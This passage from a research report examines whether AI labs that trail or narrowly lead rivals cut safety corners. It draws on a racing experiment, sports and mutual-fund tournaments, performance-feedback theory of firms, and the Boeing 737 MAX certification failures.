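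The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis done after these failures. It covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players and estimates how the odds of choosing Unsafe changed with a player's position and both players' choices in the previous round. If both had just chosen Safe, each step ahead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by 26% (a log-odds coefficient of -0.296). A player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would choose it 43% of the time when one step ahead and 57% when one step behind.

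That result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis adjusts for each player's first-round choice. Without that adjustment, the effect is 0.238, or 21% lower odds, and chance could plausibly explain it (p = 0.113).

The effect also depends on the players' last choices. If a player's own last choice was Unsafe, an interaction of +0.466 outweighs the −0.296, so being ahead goes with more Unsafe play. Adding up the estimates for each situation gives the following.

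| Previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −26% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −8% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +19% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +23% |

Fernández Domingos and Han estimate a single effect of position for all four situations. The effect is slightly positive but not significant at the 5% level, so the experiment gives no evidence that players who were behind were more reckless overall.

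However, the rules of the game may hide such an effect. A player can get a full step ahead only by choosing Unsafe two more times than the rival, so people who like choosing Unsafe tend to end up in front. Winners did choose Unsafe more often than losers on average. Adjusting for the first-round choice, a rough measure of this preference, makes the estimated effect of falling behind larger. Giving some players a head start at random would separate the effect of position from the effect of preference much more cleanly.

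The rules also gave trailing players a reason to choose Unsafe that was unrelated to the fear of falling behind. A player who was certain to lose gained 1.4 units from each Unsafe choice and risked nothing. For a player who was certain to win a nine-round game in the 60% group, each Unsafe choice added almost 7 percentage points to the chance of losing more than 100 units, an average loss of about 7 units. Real AI developers still face risk when they trail, because a dangerous model can hurt people and damage its developer even if it never reaches first place.

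There is better evidence that players copied their rivals. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were about level, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by 83% (a log-odds increase of 0.607, p = 0.002), enough to turn a 50% chance into 65%. The effect was positive and significant in every version of the main analysis that included it.

In the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, however, copying the rival has no stronger an effect than position. That analysis gives each pair its own baseline, and the effect of the rival's choice shrinks to 0.282 (p = 0.057), while the effect of being a step ahead is −0.286 (p = 0.064). Some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start, which would look like copying in the main analysis.

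In the laboratory tournaments of *No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015), people also seem to have learned recklessness from each other. The best strategy was to take no risk at all, yet fewer than 10% of people in the most competitive version played it in the first rounds. People took less risk when the experimenters stopped telling them what the winners had chosen, and when there were fewer contestants. Copying would help explain how pressure could make every lab cut corners at about the same time, regardless of which was ahead.

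Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who adopt strategies that earn well. When the maximum risk is 90%, the most successful strategy starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, this player stays half a step behind throughout and never faces a setback. Losing on purpose is better than winning here, and a lab might similarly prefer to let a competitor release a risky product first. A player who always chooses Safe does badly, because a rival can choose Unsafe once, play Safe from then on, and win by half a step at very little risk.

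Every pair in the experiment raced under the same competitive rules, so it cannot show whether racing itself made people less careful.

### Weightlifters and racing drivers

Weightlifters announce the weight they will try to lift before each attempt, so an observer can tell a risky choice from a bad result. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each athlete gets three attempts at each of two types of lift, and only successful lifts count, so choosing a heavier weight is a gamble. An athlete's rank often changes several times during a competition, which let Genakos and Pagliero compare the same person's choices at different ranks on the same day.

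Risk-taking peaked just behind the leaders. Athletes in sixth place asked for at least 1.8 kg more than they did in first place, which is half the usual increase between attempts. (A simpler estimation method gives 0.9 kg.) The effect shrank further down the rankings, and below 17th place athletes took no more risk than in first. Stafford and colleagues derived the same rise and fall for their race, in which a player far enough behind gives up. Risk-taking also jumped between third place, which wins a medal, and fourth, which doesn't. The extra risk was small. Each added kilogram lowered the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so the extra weight athletes requested in sixth place lowered it by about two points.

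Athletes also did worse under pressure at the top. At a given weight, they were at least 10% more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first. A leader can therefore fail more often without choosing to take more risk, so counting only failed lifts would have misidentified the risk-takers.

That is a problem for studies of motor racing, which usually measure risk by counting crashes. Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007), in *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, found that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, crashed more often when many lower-ranked rivals were close enough to overtake them in the standings. This threat from below mattered more than the opportunity to move up, and it mattered most when the rankings were stable. If labs behave like these drivers, the danger comes from having rivals close behind, as the thin-lead hypothesis predicts.

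Formula One drivers who collide also tend to have similar records of wins and losses that season. Researchers writing in INSEAD Knowledge, a business-school magazine, found this pattern in 506 collisions among 193,395 pairings of drivers from 1970 to 2014.

Weightlifters reacted to pursuers in the opposite way. Compared with athletes who had close rivals on both sides, they asked for 1.2 kg less when only the athlete below them was close, and 1.2 kg more when only the athlete above was close. One plausible reason for the difference is that a weightlifter can protect a place with an easy lift, while a driver has to drive hard to keep one. A leading AI lab is like the driver if customers move to whichever model is newest and best, because it has to keep releasing quickly. If customers would leave after a serious accident, the lab has a reason to be careful, like the weightlifter.

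Another NASCAR study, *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style* (Wood, O'Roark and Demblowski, 2012), found that in the races leading up to the season's playoffs, a driver's rank relative to the leader predicted accidents better than the gap in points. If the same holds for AI labs, a measure like the Epoch index would be less useful, because it records gaps more reliably than it ranks labs that are close together.

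Some contests show no effect of position on risk. *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* examined professional teams that started from unequal positions and found no support for the idea that teams gamble at the end because they have nothing to lose.

### Mutual funds

Investors move money into the funds that did best over the past year, and managers earn fees on the money they manage, so a manager who is behind in June has a reason to take more risk. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991 and found that mid-year losers increased their funds' volatility more than mid-year winners did. The result supports the laggard hypothesis, but a comparison of two groups can't show whether risk rises steadily as rank falls or peaks in the middle.

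Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, measured volatility from daily instead of monthly returns and found that the difference between losing and winning funds disappeared. He traced the earlier result to a bias in the monthly estimates.

In *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024) used daily data from 1999 to 2022. Relative to funds in the middle, those leading at mid-year cut their annual volatility by 0.421 percentage points, and those trailing cut theirs by 0.337 points. The middle funds thus took the most risk, as the weightlifters just behind the leaders did.

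Chen and colleagues argue that the leading funds were protecting their position, since those with the largest leads became the most cautious and the effect was greater later in the year. Their explanation also fits the 1996 result, because losers would look reckless by comparison if the winners had become more careful. Similarly, if an AI lab that is behind tests less than the leader, it may have cut its testing or the leader may have increased its own. The only way to tell is to compare each lab's testing with its own past practice.

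In the model behind the study, each contestant chooses how much risk to take, and only first place wins a prize. With two contestants, the leader always plays safe in the final period. With three or more, the leader plays safe only if the lead is large enough, because one of several rivals may get lucky. The lead needed grows with the number of rivals. Everyone else takes as much risk as possible. This gives another argument for the thin-lead hypothesis, and suggests that a lab a few weeks ahead of several competitors would not feel secure enough to slow down.

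### From contestants to companies

In a 2017 article for the World Economic Forum, Genakos himself extended the comparison to companies, suggesting that a drug company that is behind in a patent race may start exploring riskier projects. But pursuing an unlikely drug, like attempting a heavier barbell or holding a more volatile portfolio, means taking a bigger gamble without necessarily skipping a safety step. The Unsafe option in the race experiment is closer to corner-cutting because it trades safety directly for speed.

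In these contests, the person who takes a risk suffers most of the harm if it fails. A weightlifter who attempts too much weight fails the lift, and in the experiment only the player who chose Unsafe could suffer the setback. Car racing and fund management are partial exceptions, since a driver can involve others in a crash and investors share a fund's losses. An AI lab that releases a dangerous model can harm millions of people who had no part in the decision. Self-interest would then restrain the lab less than it restrains a weightlifter, so these studies could understate how much risk labs take. But people may be more careful with strangers' lives than with a £2 prize, so the studies could also overstate it.

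Contestants also know their standing better than labs do. Weightlifters, for example, can read the rankings off a public board. The AI race has no fixed end, whereas a sports competition or a fund's year ends on a known date, which gives a trailing contestant a last chance to gamble.

Who owns a trailing lab could affect how much risk it takes. Chen and colleagues unexpectedly found that trailing fund managers became more cautious, and they suggest that these managers feared being fired. A manager running a trailing AI division for a parent company might be cautious for the same reason. Mark Zuckerberg does not have that reason, because he controls the votes at Meta.

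## Do companies that miss their targets take more risk?

After a bad half-year, a fund manager has reason to play safe if he fears dismissal, or to gamble if he hopes to win back investors. Companies face the same conflict, and researchers have argued about how they resolve it since Richard Cyert and James March published *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* in 1963. The part of their theory that covers responses to good and bad results, now called performance feedback, is the closest thing to a general theory behind the laggard hypothesis.

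### From a missed target to a risky decision

Cyert and March assumed that managers lack the time and information to find the best course, so they settle for results that are good enough. The aspiration level is the lowest result that managers find acceptable, although "aspiration" usually means something to strive for.

A firm regularly compares its results with this aspiration level. It carries on as before if results are above the level, but if they are below it, managers look for a remedy. They usually start close to the problem and look elsewhere if nothing there works. They stop at the first remedy they expect to lift results above the aspiration level, even if a better one exists. An AI lab with a late model would presumably start with its release schedule, which includes safety testing.

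This search can increase risk in two ways. Remedies far from a firm's usual practice have less certain results. Managers also become more willing to accept uncertainty, because they care more about repairing a failure than adding to a success. In *Investment and the behavioral theory of the firm*, the organisational theorist Greve (2003) treats search and tolerance for risk as separate mechanisms, and adds that spare resources can also start a search. A rich firm may therefore experiment even when it is meeting its targets.

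Firms take their aspiration levels from their own past results and from the results of their peers. The usual formula for the historical level is

A(t) = a · A(t − 1) + (1 − a) · P(t − 1)

where A is the aspiration level, P is performance and a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the old aspiration level. In a study of Japanese shipbuilders, Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, found that a value of 0.3 best fitted the data for return on assets.

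Suppose a firm aspired to a return of 10% last year and earned 6%. If a is 0.3, its new aspiration level is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6, or 7.2%. A return of 6.5% this year would fall short of that level, even though it is higher than last year's return. Audia and Greve estimated a at 0.1 for return on equity, which would lower the aspiration level to 6.4% and make the same 6.5% a success. Their peer standard is the average result of the other firms that year. If competitors averaged 5%, the firm has met the peer standard regardless of its own past returns.

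The historical target also adapts to recent performance. Two more years at 6.5% would lower it from 7.2% to under 6.6%, so the theory predicts that firms get used to mediocre results.

### Radio stations and shipbuilders

The theory went largely untested for thirty years. According to INSEAD's *Performance is Not a Predictor of Change* (2020), Greve realised in 1993 that he could test it with radio station data he had collected for an unrelated dissertation. In a study published in 1998, he examined whether stations with poor results were more likely to change format, the type of programming they broadcast. Changing format is risky because a station can lose its old listeners without attracting new ones.

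Stations became more likely to change format as their performance fell, but the effect was weaker below the aspiration level than above it. Audia and Greve report that for the riskiest format changes, the effect disappeared below the aspiration level.

Greve's *Organizational Learning from Performance Feedback* (2003) describes the same asymmetry more generally. An improvement in results often makes a firm much less likely to change, while an equally large decline makes it barely more likely to. If so, much of the difference between successful and failing firms comes from the caution of the successful ones. Chen and colleagues explained the behaviour of leading mutual funds similarly.

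Greve (2003) then studied shipbuilding firms in *A behavioral theory of R&D expenditures and innovations*, separating research spending from the launch of the resulting products. The theory predicts that poor results should increase both, because they prompt a search for solutions and make managers more tolerant of risk. Among firms below their aspiration level, those with worse results did spend more on research, but they were no more likely to take the riskier step of launching an innovation.

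Some firms respond to poor results by cutting costs. *Cost reduction vs innovative search in R&D* finds that firms' research spending falls steadily as their performance relative to peers gets worse. An AI lab that responded this way might shrink its safety team without becoming bolder about what it released.

*Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship* (Verver, van Zelst and colleagues, 2018) combined 259 results from 154 studies and likewise found stronger evidence that performance affects companies' search for remedies than that it affects actual change. So a company that has fallen behind and reorganises its research group or hires expensive scientists is doing what the theory predicts best, and those moves are weak evidence that it will also skip a safety test.

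### How large is the effect?

The largest of these meta-analyses, *Unfinished business* (2023), covers 205 studies and almost 3.4 million firm-years. Firms responded more the further their performance fell below the aspiration level, but the average correlation was only −0.076 (negative because worse performance went with a larger response). Squaring the correlation shows that performance accounted for about 0.6% of the variation in firms' responses.

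A researcher would need about 1,350 independent observations to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small at the usual 5% significance level. There are about a dozen main AI labs, so even if performance feedback affected them as it affects the average firm, a comparison between them would probably fail to detect the effect.

But the effect on AI labs could be larger than the average. The meta-analysis combines responses as different as research spending, strategic change and risk-taking, and uses correlations that do not adjust for other differences between firms. Noisy measurements also push correlations towards zero.

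Among companies that beat their targets, the overall correlation was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers then averaged the positive and negative results separately and got 0.087 and −0.077, but sorting results by sign guarantees that neither average is zero. The disagreement among studies about whether success makes firms more or less active is more useful, because it suggests that it would be rash to assume a lab becomes careful once it takes the lead.

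The same meta-analysis tests whether executives' pay affects how companies respond to poor performance. Studies that took account of bonuses, stock options or share ownership found about the same response as studies that didn't. This is weak evidence about the effect of pay, because it doesn't compare executives who have large bonuses with executives who don't.

Part of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "risk". Hahn and Lehman (2022), in *Towards a Multi-Dimensional Perspective of Performance Feedback and Risk Taking*, point out that some researchers study how readily a firm gambles and others how much it stakes. A lab that releases many modest models after light testing would look reckless only on the first measure, and a lab that releases one very capable model after extensive testing only on the second. Researchers also differ over whether a firm's target, or "aspiration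 level", concerns current performance or accumulated wealth. A conglomerate's AI division can perform badly in a year when its parent has more money than ever.

### When failure makes firms cautious

In 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that failure instead makes firms take less risk. In their theory, called threat rigidity, people who feel threatened become anxious, take in less information and fall back on what they already know. A failing firm would therefore become less able to think of risky remedies, let alone adopt them. Other psychologists make the same prediction, arguing that most people want security above all and protect what they have left when things go badly.

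Audia and Greve found only six earlier studies that had detected an effect on firms' risk-taking when performance fell below the aspiration level. Four suggested that poor performance led to more risk-taking, and two suggested that it led to less.

March and Zur Shapira had already suggested how to reconcile the two theories. They argued that managers focus either on the aspiration level or on the survival point, the level of performance at which the firm fails. Managers focused on the aspiration level see a poor result as a gap to close and take more risk as the gap widens, while those focused on survival see it as a step towards bankruptcy and take less risk.

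Audia and Greve add that managers focus on whichever is closer, the firm's target or the point at which it would fail. A firm with plenty of resources can survive much worse results. Suppose that two firms need a score of 100 to be satisfied and both score 70, but the rich firm would fail at 20 and the poor one at 60. Both are 30 points from their target. The rich firm is 50 points from failure, so its managers concentrate on the target and take risks. The poor firm is only 10 points from failure, so its managers play safe.

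They tested this on 11 shipbuilders listed on the Tokyo and Osaka stock exchanges between 1974 and 1995, treating factory expansion as the risky decision. Demand for ships fluctuates wildly, and a manager who expanded at the wrong time could not easily undo it, because shipyard machinery is specialised and hard to move and the firms had promised their workers employment for life.

Across all the firms Audia and Greve analysed, firms expanded their factories less when their returns were poor relative to their own history, contrary to the laggard hypothesis. But this average combined firms that reacted in opposite ways. Their estimates for machinery imply the following differences between a firm whose return on equity is 10 percentage points below its historical aspiration level and the same firm on target.

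| Employees | Difference in value of machinery at year's end |
|---|---|
| 538 (the smallest firm) | 7% lower |
| 1,600 | None |
| 10,000 | 13% higher |
| 78,104 (the largest firm) | 31% higher |

The size at which firms switch from caution to boldness is uncertain. It is about 1,600 employees when expansion is measured by machinery, but 4,000 to 6,600 when buildings and workers are included. The evidence that small firms become cautious is also more consistent than the evidence that large firms become bold. When performance was measured by return on assets instead of return on equity, the largest firms showed no clear response to poor results on the broader measure of expansion.

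Audia and Greve still found a difference between small and large firms after adjusting for cash flow, which suggests that the small firms didn't hold back simply because they had run out of cash. They also found that expansion increased the share of cash that small firms spent on interest, but not the share that large firms spent. This supports the idea that small firms had more to fear.

The shipbuilders did the opposite of what the simplest funding hypothesis predicts. If AI labs behaved the same way, a trailing division of a rich company would be more dangerous than a trailing start-up. Both would be under pressure from being behind, but their funding would determine how they responded.

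But building a shipyard uses up money that a struggling firm needs to survive, whereas skipping a safety test saves money and brings in revenue sooner. A manager worried only about survival might therefore refuse to build the shipyard but skip the test.

*Motivation and Ability* (Ref, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses experiments and company records to separate the desire to take risks from the ability to do so. As performance falls further below target, the desire rises, levels off and then rises again, while the ability declines. Firms therefore take the most risk when they are moderately below target, much like the weightlifters just behind the leaders.

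That peak depends on risks being expensive. Betting on an enormous new model takes a great deal of computing power, so a lab that is far behind and has little money may be unable to try. Shortening a test costs almost nothing. If Ref and colleagues are right about the desire for risk, cheap forms of corner-cutting could keep increasing long after a lab has become too weak to make expensive bets. A lab with a rich parent company could still do both.

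*Missed It By 'That Much'* (2026) draws on gambling research to argue that firms that narrowly miss their targets become frustrated, dwell on what might have been and take more risk than the shortfall justifies. If so, a lab one point behind first place would be more tempted to cut corners than one six points behind.

The shipbuilding study has only 11 firms, and employee numbers are a rough measure of how much money a firm can draw on. The study leaves out 12 other builders of medium and large ships because they were not publicly listed and Audia and Greve could not get their accounts. Many of them appeared to be family firms. The study therefore compares large and small companies with similar ownership, and cannot show whether a wealthy owner has the same effect as a large balance sheet.

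### Cheating and accidents

A manager can openly defend a new factory or radio format even if it fails, but corner-cutting is harder to defend. Studies of misconduct and accidents are therefore closer to the kind of behaviour this report examines, though their findings differ from study to study.

Jared Harris and Philip Bromiley's *Incentives to Cheat* (2007) studies American companies that had to correct their published accounts because of irregularities. Companies were more likely to misstate their accounts after performing poorly relative to their peers, and when they paid their executives heavily in stock options. This fits the laggard hypothesis, but false accounts hide a shortfall rather than closing it, so the nearest equivalent at an AI lab is an inflated benchmark score.

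In *Why "Good" Firms Do Bad Things* (2010), Yuri Mishina and colleagues found that large American manufacturers were more likely to break the law when they were outperforming their peers or investors' expectations. Success can make managers overconfident, and they may also fear that they cannot repeat it. Both could affect managers at the leading AI lab, especially if its investors had come to expect it to stay in front.

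Both studies count only misconduct that somebody discovered. Regulators and journalists may look harder at prominent companies, or at companies whose share prices have collapsed, and either would distort the measured relation between performance and misconduct. Outsiders also watch some AI labs far more closely than others.

Peter Madsen's *Perils and Profits* (2013) found that accidents and lesser safety incidents at American airlines were most common when an airline's profits were close to its target. Airlines far above or far below their targets had fewer. One plausible reason is that a small saving on maintenance or training can help an airline reach a target it would otherwise narrowly miss, but can't make up a large shortfall and isn't needed when profits are well above the target.

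If AI labs follow this pattern, a lab that is behind takes the most risk when it has nearly caught up. Releasing a model three weeks early might put it in the lead if it is three weeks behind, but would gain it little if it is a year behind. Labs might therefore become less careful as they close the gap, at least at first, which is the opposite of what the laggard hypothesis predicts.

In a 2007 study of American freight railroads, Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin used accident rates to define an aspiration level for safety. When a railroad's accident rate was near that level, it learned mainly from its own experience. When the rate was well above or below it, the railroad learned more from other railroads, including their accidents. Missing a target can thus lead a company to look for safer methods, provided the target concerns safety. An AI lab that tracked its safety incidents as closely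 as its benchmark scores might respond to a quarter with too many incidents by improving its tests.

### Which target does an AI lab have?

To predict a lab's behavior, the theory needs the lab's aspiration level, and the obvious choices can lead to different predictions. For example, a lab that scores three points below the leader on the Epoch index but ten points above its own previous model has missed its target if the target is the leader's score, but beaten it if the target is its own past score.

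The shipbuilders responded to their own past results but showed no response to their peers' results. Radio stations responded strongly to their peers. Audia and Greve suggest that managers look to peers when the firms in an industry are alike, as radio stations are, and to their own past when they see their firm as unusual. AI labs sell similar products and test them on the same public benchmarks, so they are probably more like radio stations. The laggard hypothesis depends on labs responding to their peers, because it is about a lab's position relative to its rivals.

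Even then, a lab can choose which rivals to compare itself with. *Self-Assessment versus Self-Improvement Motives*, a meta-analysis of 99 studies, argues that how a firm responds depends on which peers it picks and why. A Chinese lab may compare itself with OpenAI or with other Chinese labs, and a lab that gives away its models may care mainly about others that do the same. Managers can also protect their pride by choosing a flattering comparison, which, as *Unfinished business* notes, reduces the pressure to respond to a poor result. A chief executive who points to the one benchmark on which the company leads may be misleading investors, but one who sincerely believes that benchmark matters most has less reason to take risks.

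The aspiration level is the lowest result a lab considers acceptable, so a lab that wants to be first can miss that goal without falling below its aspiration level. A fast follower that plans to reproduce the leader's capabilities within six months, and does so in five, has met its target. Performance feedback theory would not predict extra risk-taking from it, even though the index would show it well behind. A lab equally far behind that regards anything below first place as a failure would be under pressure.

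A leader can also miss its target. Greve's book gives the example of General Motors, whose share of the American car market fell from 49% in 1980 to below 40% in 1987. It was still the world's largest carmaker, but its managers were used to a much stronger position. They invested in Asian carmakers, built cars jointly with Toyota, created the Saturn brand and continued a factory programme that eventually cost $40 billion. Greve concedes that the factory programme began before the fall in market share had become a serious problem. The other projects look like attempts to regain market share, but none is an example of neglecting safety.

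An AI lab used to a long lead could react similarly when its lead shrank. Suppose a lab is used to leading by 12 months, and its lead suddenly falls to 2 months and stays there. With a = 0.3, its aspiration level changes as follows.

| Model release | Lead it regards as acceptable | Actual lead | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First after the fall | 12 months | 2 months | 10 months |
| Second | 5 months | 2 months | 3 months |
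| Third | 2.9 months | 2 months | 0.9 months |
| Fourth | 2.3 months | 2 months | 0.3 months |

A lab that judges itself against its past lead should feel the most pressure just after that lead shrinks, and less as it gets used to the narrower one. Under the thin-lead hypothesis, the pressure lasts as long as rivals are close behind. OpenAI's long lead with GPT-4 ended in February 2024. If it cut corners because it had missed its own historical standard, its testing should have suffered most soon afterwards and then stabilised or recovered, even though its rivals stayed close. If the cause was the thin lead, its testing should not have recovered in this way.

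The same adaptation would eventually make a lab that always stayed behind comfortable with its results, but only if it judged them against its own past. A lab that judged itself against its rivals would keep falling short until it caught up or gave up, because rivals' results keep rising.

Revenue is another standard, and it can conflict with capability. A lab with the best model may miss its sales forecast, while one with a mediocre model may exceed its forecast because it already has a large audience. Poor sales can also threaten the survival of an independent lab that needs new investment, and the shipbuilding results suggest that its managers would then avoid expensive gambles. When ChatGPT appeared, Alphabet was behind in chatbots but still hugely profitable. Its managers had a gap to close and little reason to fear bankruptcy, a combination associated with bolder decisions at the largest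 shipbuilders.

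## Did pressure to catch up cause the Boeing 737 MAX failures?

In 2011 Boeing was also a large, profitable company that had fallen behind. Airbus, its only serious rival in big passenger jets, was selling a more fuel-efficient version of its short-haul aircraft, and Boeing had nothing to match it. Boeing responded with the 737 MAX. Two of them crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board.

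The fullest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. They had about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so they could trace the effect of commercial pressure on particular engineering decisions.

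### A customer defects

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing aircraft with new engines, and promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing's managers were not alarmed at first. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran the commercial aircraft business, told employees that he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737. He preferred to build an all-new small aircraft towards the end of the decade.

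That spring, according to the New York Times, the head of American Airlines warned Boeing's chief executive by phone that American was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, so Boeing was about to do worse than it had in the past, and worse than its rival. On 20 July American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus, half of them A320neos. It also committed to 200 from Boeing, including 100 of a re-engined 737 that Boeing had not yet launched. Boeing launched it on 30 August, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft.

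An industry analyst estimated at the time that putting new engines on the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for developing a new aircraft. The cheaper plan was also quicker, but the MAX still did not carry passengers until May 2017, sixteen months after the A320neo.

Boeing reversed its plans within seven months, which is the best evidence that pressure from Airbus shaped the MAX. Without the A320neo, Boeing would probably have designed a new aircraft. But putting new engines on an old design is not corner-cutting, since Airbus had just done the same thing while it was ahead.

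### From bigger engines to MCAS

The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits low to the ground, so the MAX's larger engines would not fit in the old position. Boeing mounted them further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed the aircraft's nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots.

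The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading of only one. The House Transportation Committee (2020) said in a September fact sheet that this violated long-standing engineering principles and an FAA requirement. In a draft review from February 2019, however, the FAA's own staff found nothing in the certification of MCAS that broke the rules.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading activated MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

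The Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault the day before the crash. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut the power to the tail control. They landed safely, but their log entry left out how they had done it, so the airline's poor record-keeping contributed to the crash. But the earlier flight also shows that a pilot who understood the problem could save the aircraft, and few pilots knew that MCAS existed.

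### The campaign against simulators

Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the previous 737 to move to the MAX after a short computer course. Simulator training would have cost airlines more, and some had too few simulators. Boeing made avoiding simulator training a design objective.

Boeing also stood to lose money if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX. In December 2011 it agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per plane if that happened. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so Boeing could have afforded the discount, which would have taken about 7 or 8% of that.

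The training goal affected the design. In 2013 an engineer asked for a synthetic airspeed indicator, which lets pilots check the measured speed against a computer's estimate. Boeing had already fitted one to its 787. Managers refused because of the cost and because the device might lead to simulator training. That June, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

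The House staff found less evidence that cost or haste explains why MCAS relied on a single sensor. Michael Teal, the programme's chief engineer, approved a more powerful version of the system in March 2016. He later told the staff he had not known that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. If that is true, he did not knowingly trade safety for time. Haste could explain why he did not know, but so could poor organisation, since none of the MAX's engineers reported to him.

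Other signs of hurry were plainer. Programme managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from repeat testing of the aircraft's electronics. After redesigning MCAS in 2016, Boeing did not reassess what would happen if the system or its inputs failed. That omission is the clearest case of corner-cutting in MCAS's development, because Boeing had analysed such failures for the earlier version.

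### What Boeing kept from the FAA

Boeing already had evidence that MCAS could be dangerous. In November 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and he judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018.

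Some of Boeing's authorised representatives also knew. These are employees whom the FAA allows to check aircraft on its behalf. The House staff's findings on MCAS and a related cockpit alert include the following.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | Who knew | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot responded too slowly to MCAS | Engineers, test pilots and, at some point, at least four authorised representatives | Nothing before the crashes, as far as the investigators could find |
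| March 2016 | Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speed | The two heads of the MAX programme, who approved it | Officials who agreed that day to drop MCAS from the pilots' manual learned of the change only after the first crash |
| June 2016 | Staff questioned the effects of bad sensor data and repeated activation | Engineers, test pilots and an authorised representative | The representative did not pass on the concerns |
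| August 2017 | Boeing found that a warning of disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAXs | Engineers and an authorised representative | Boeing disclosed it after the first crash |

Boeing did not have to give the FAA the simulator result, and some of the other omissions broke no rule. But the approved design called for a working warning on every MAX, even though the FAA did not consider the warning essential to safety. Boeing planned to wait until 2020 to fix the fault and had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working warning by the time of the Lion Air crash.

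The criminal case concerned a narrower deception. The FAA has separate groups that decide whether an aircraft is safe to fly and what training its pilots need. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had misled the training group about the speeds at which MCAS could operate. That group had approved the computer course in 2016, which the FAA estimated would take pilots about two hours.

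In a statement on the settlement, quoted by Inside Defense, Boeing attributed the offence to two former employees. The House staff's evidence suggests the problem went beyond them. Other employees had agreed in 2013 to play down MCAS, and in 2016 Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for their work on the computer course. The chief technical pilot boasted in 2017 that by talking airlines out of simulators he saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$". Prosecutors later charged him with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

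### The case in court

Boeing avoided prosecution in 2021 by agreeing to pay over $2.5 billion and improve its controls against fraud. In January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. That May, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to "design, implement, and enforce" an adequate compliance programme, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Boeing Company*.

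Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. After Donald Trump returned to office, the Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. According to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), the new settlement consisted of a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the victims' families and $455 million for Boeing's compliance, safety and quality programmes.

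O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he thought the settlement failed to secure the necessary accountability. He had earlier said that Boeing's offence could be considered "the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history". An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and refused in May to hear the families again (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Civil claims continue, and Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* describes preparations for a third jury trial over damages from the Ethiopian crash.

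No court has convicted Boeing over the MAX, so its 2021 admissions have never been tested in a full trial, but the courts did consider whether the deception led to the deaths. Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that if Boeing had been honest, pilots would have received training that would have prevented both crashes. Cassell represents one side, but Judge O'Connor accepted that the people on board were victims of the crime. That supports a link between Boeing's campaign against simulator training and the deaths, but it doesn't establish how much of that campaign was due to competition from Airbus.

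### Airbus, the shareholders or the regulator?

Competition with Airbus explains Boeing's decision to put new engines on the 737 and much of the hurry that followed. It also helps explain Boeing's campaign against simulator training, since an airline whose pilots needed extensive retraining would have had less reason to stay with Boeing. But a manufacturer that was ahead would also want to offer cheap training, and might sign a contract like Southwest's to win a large order.

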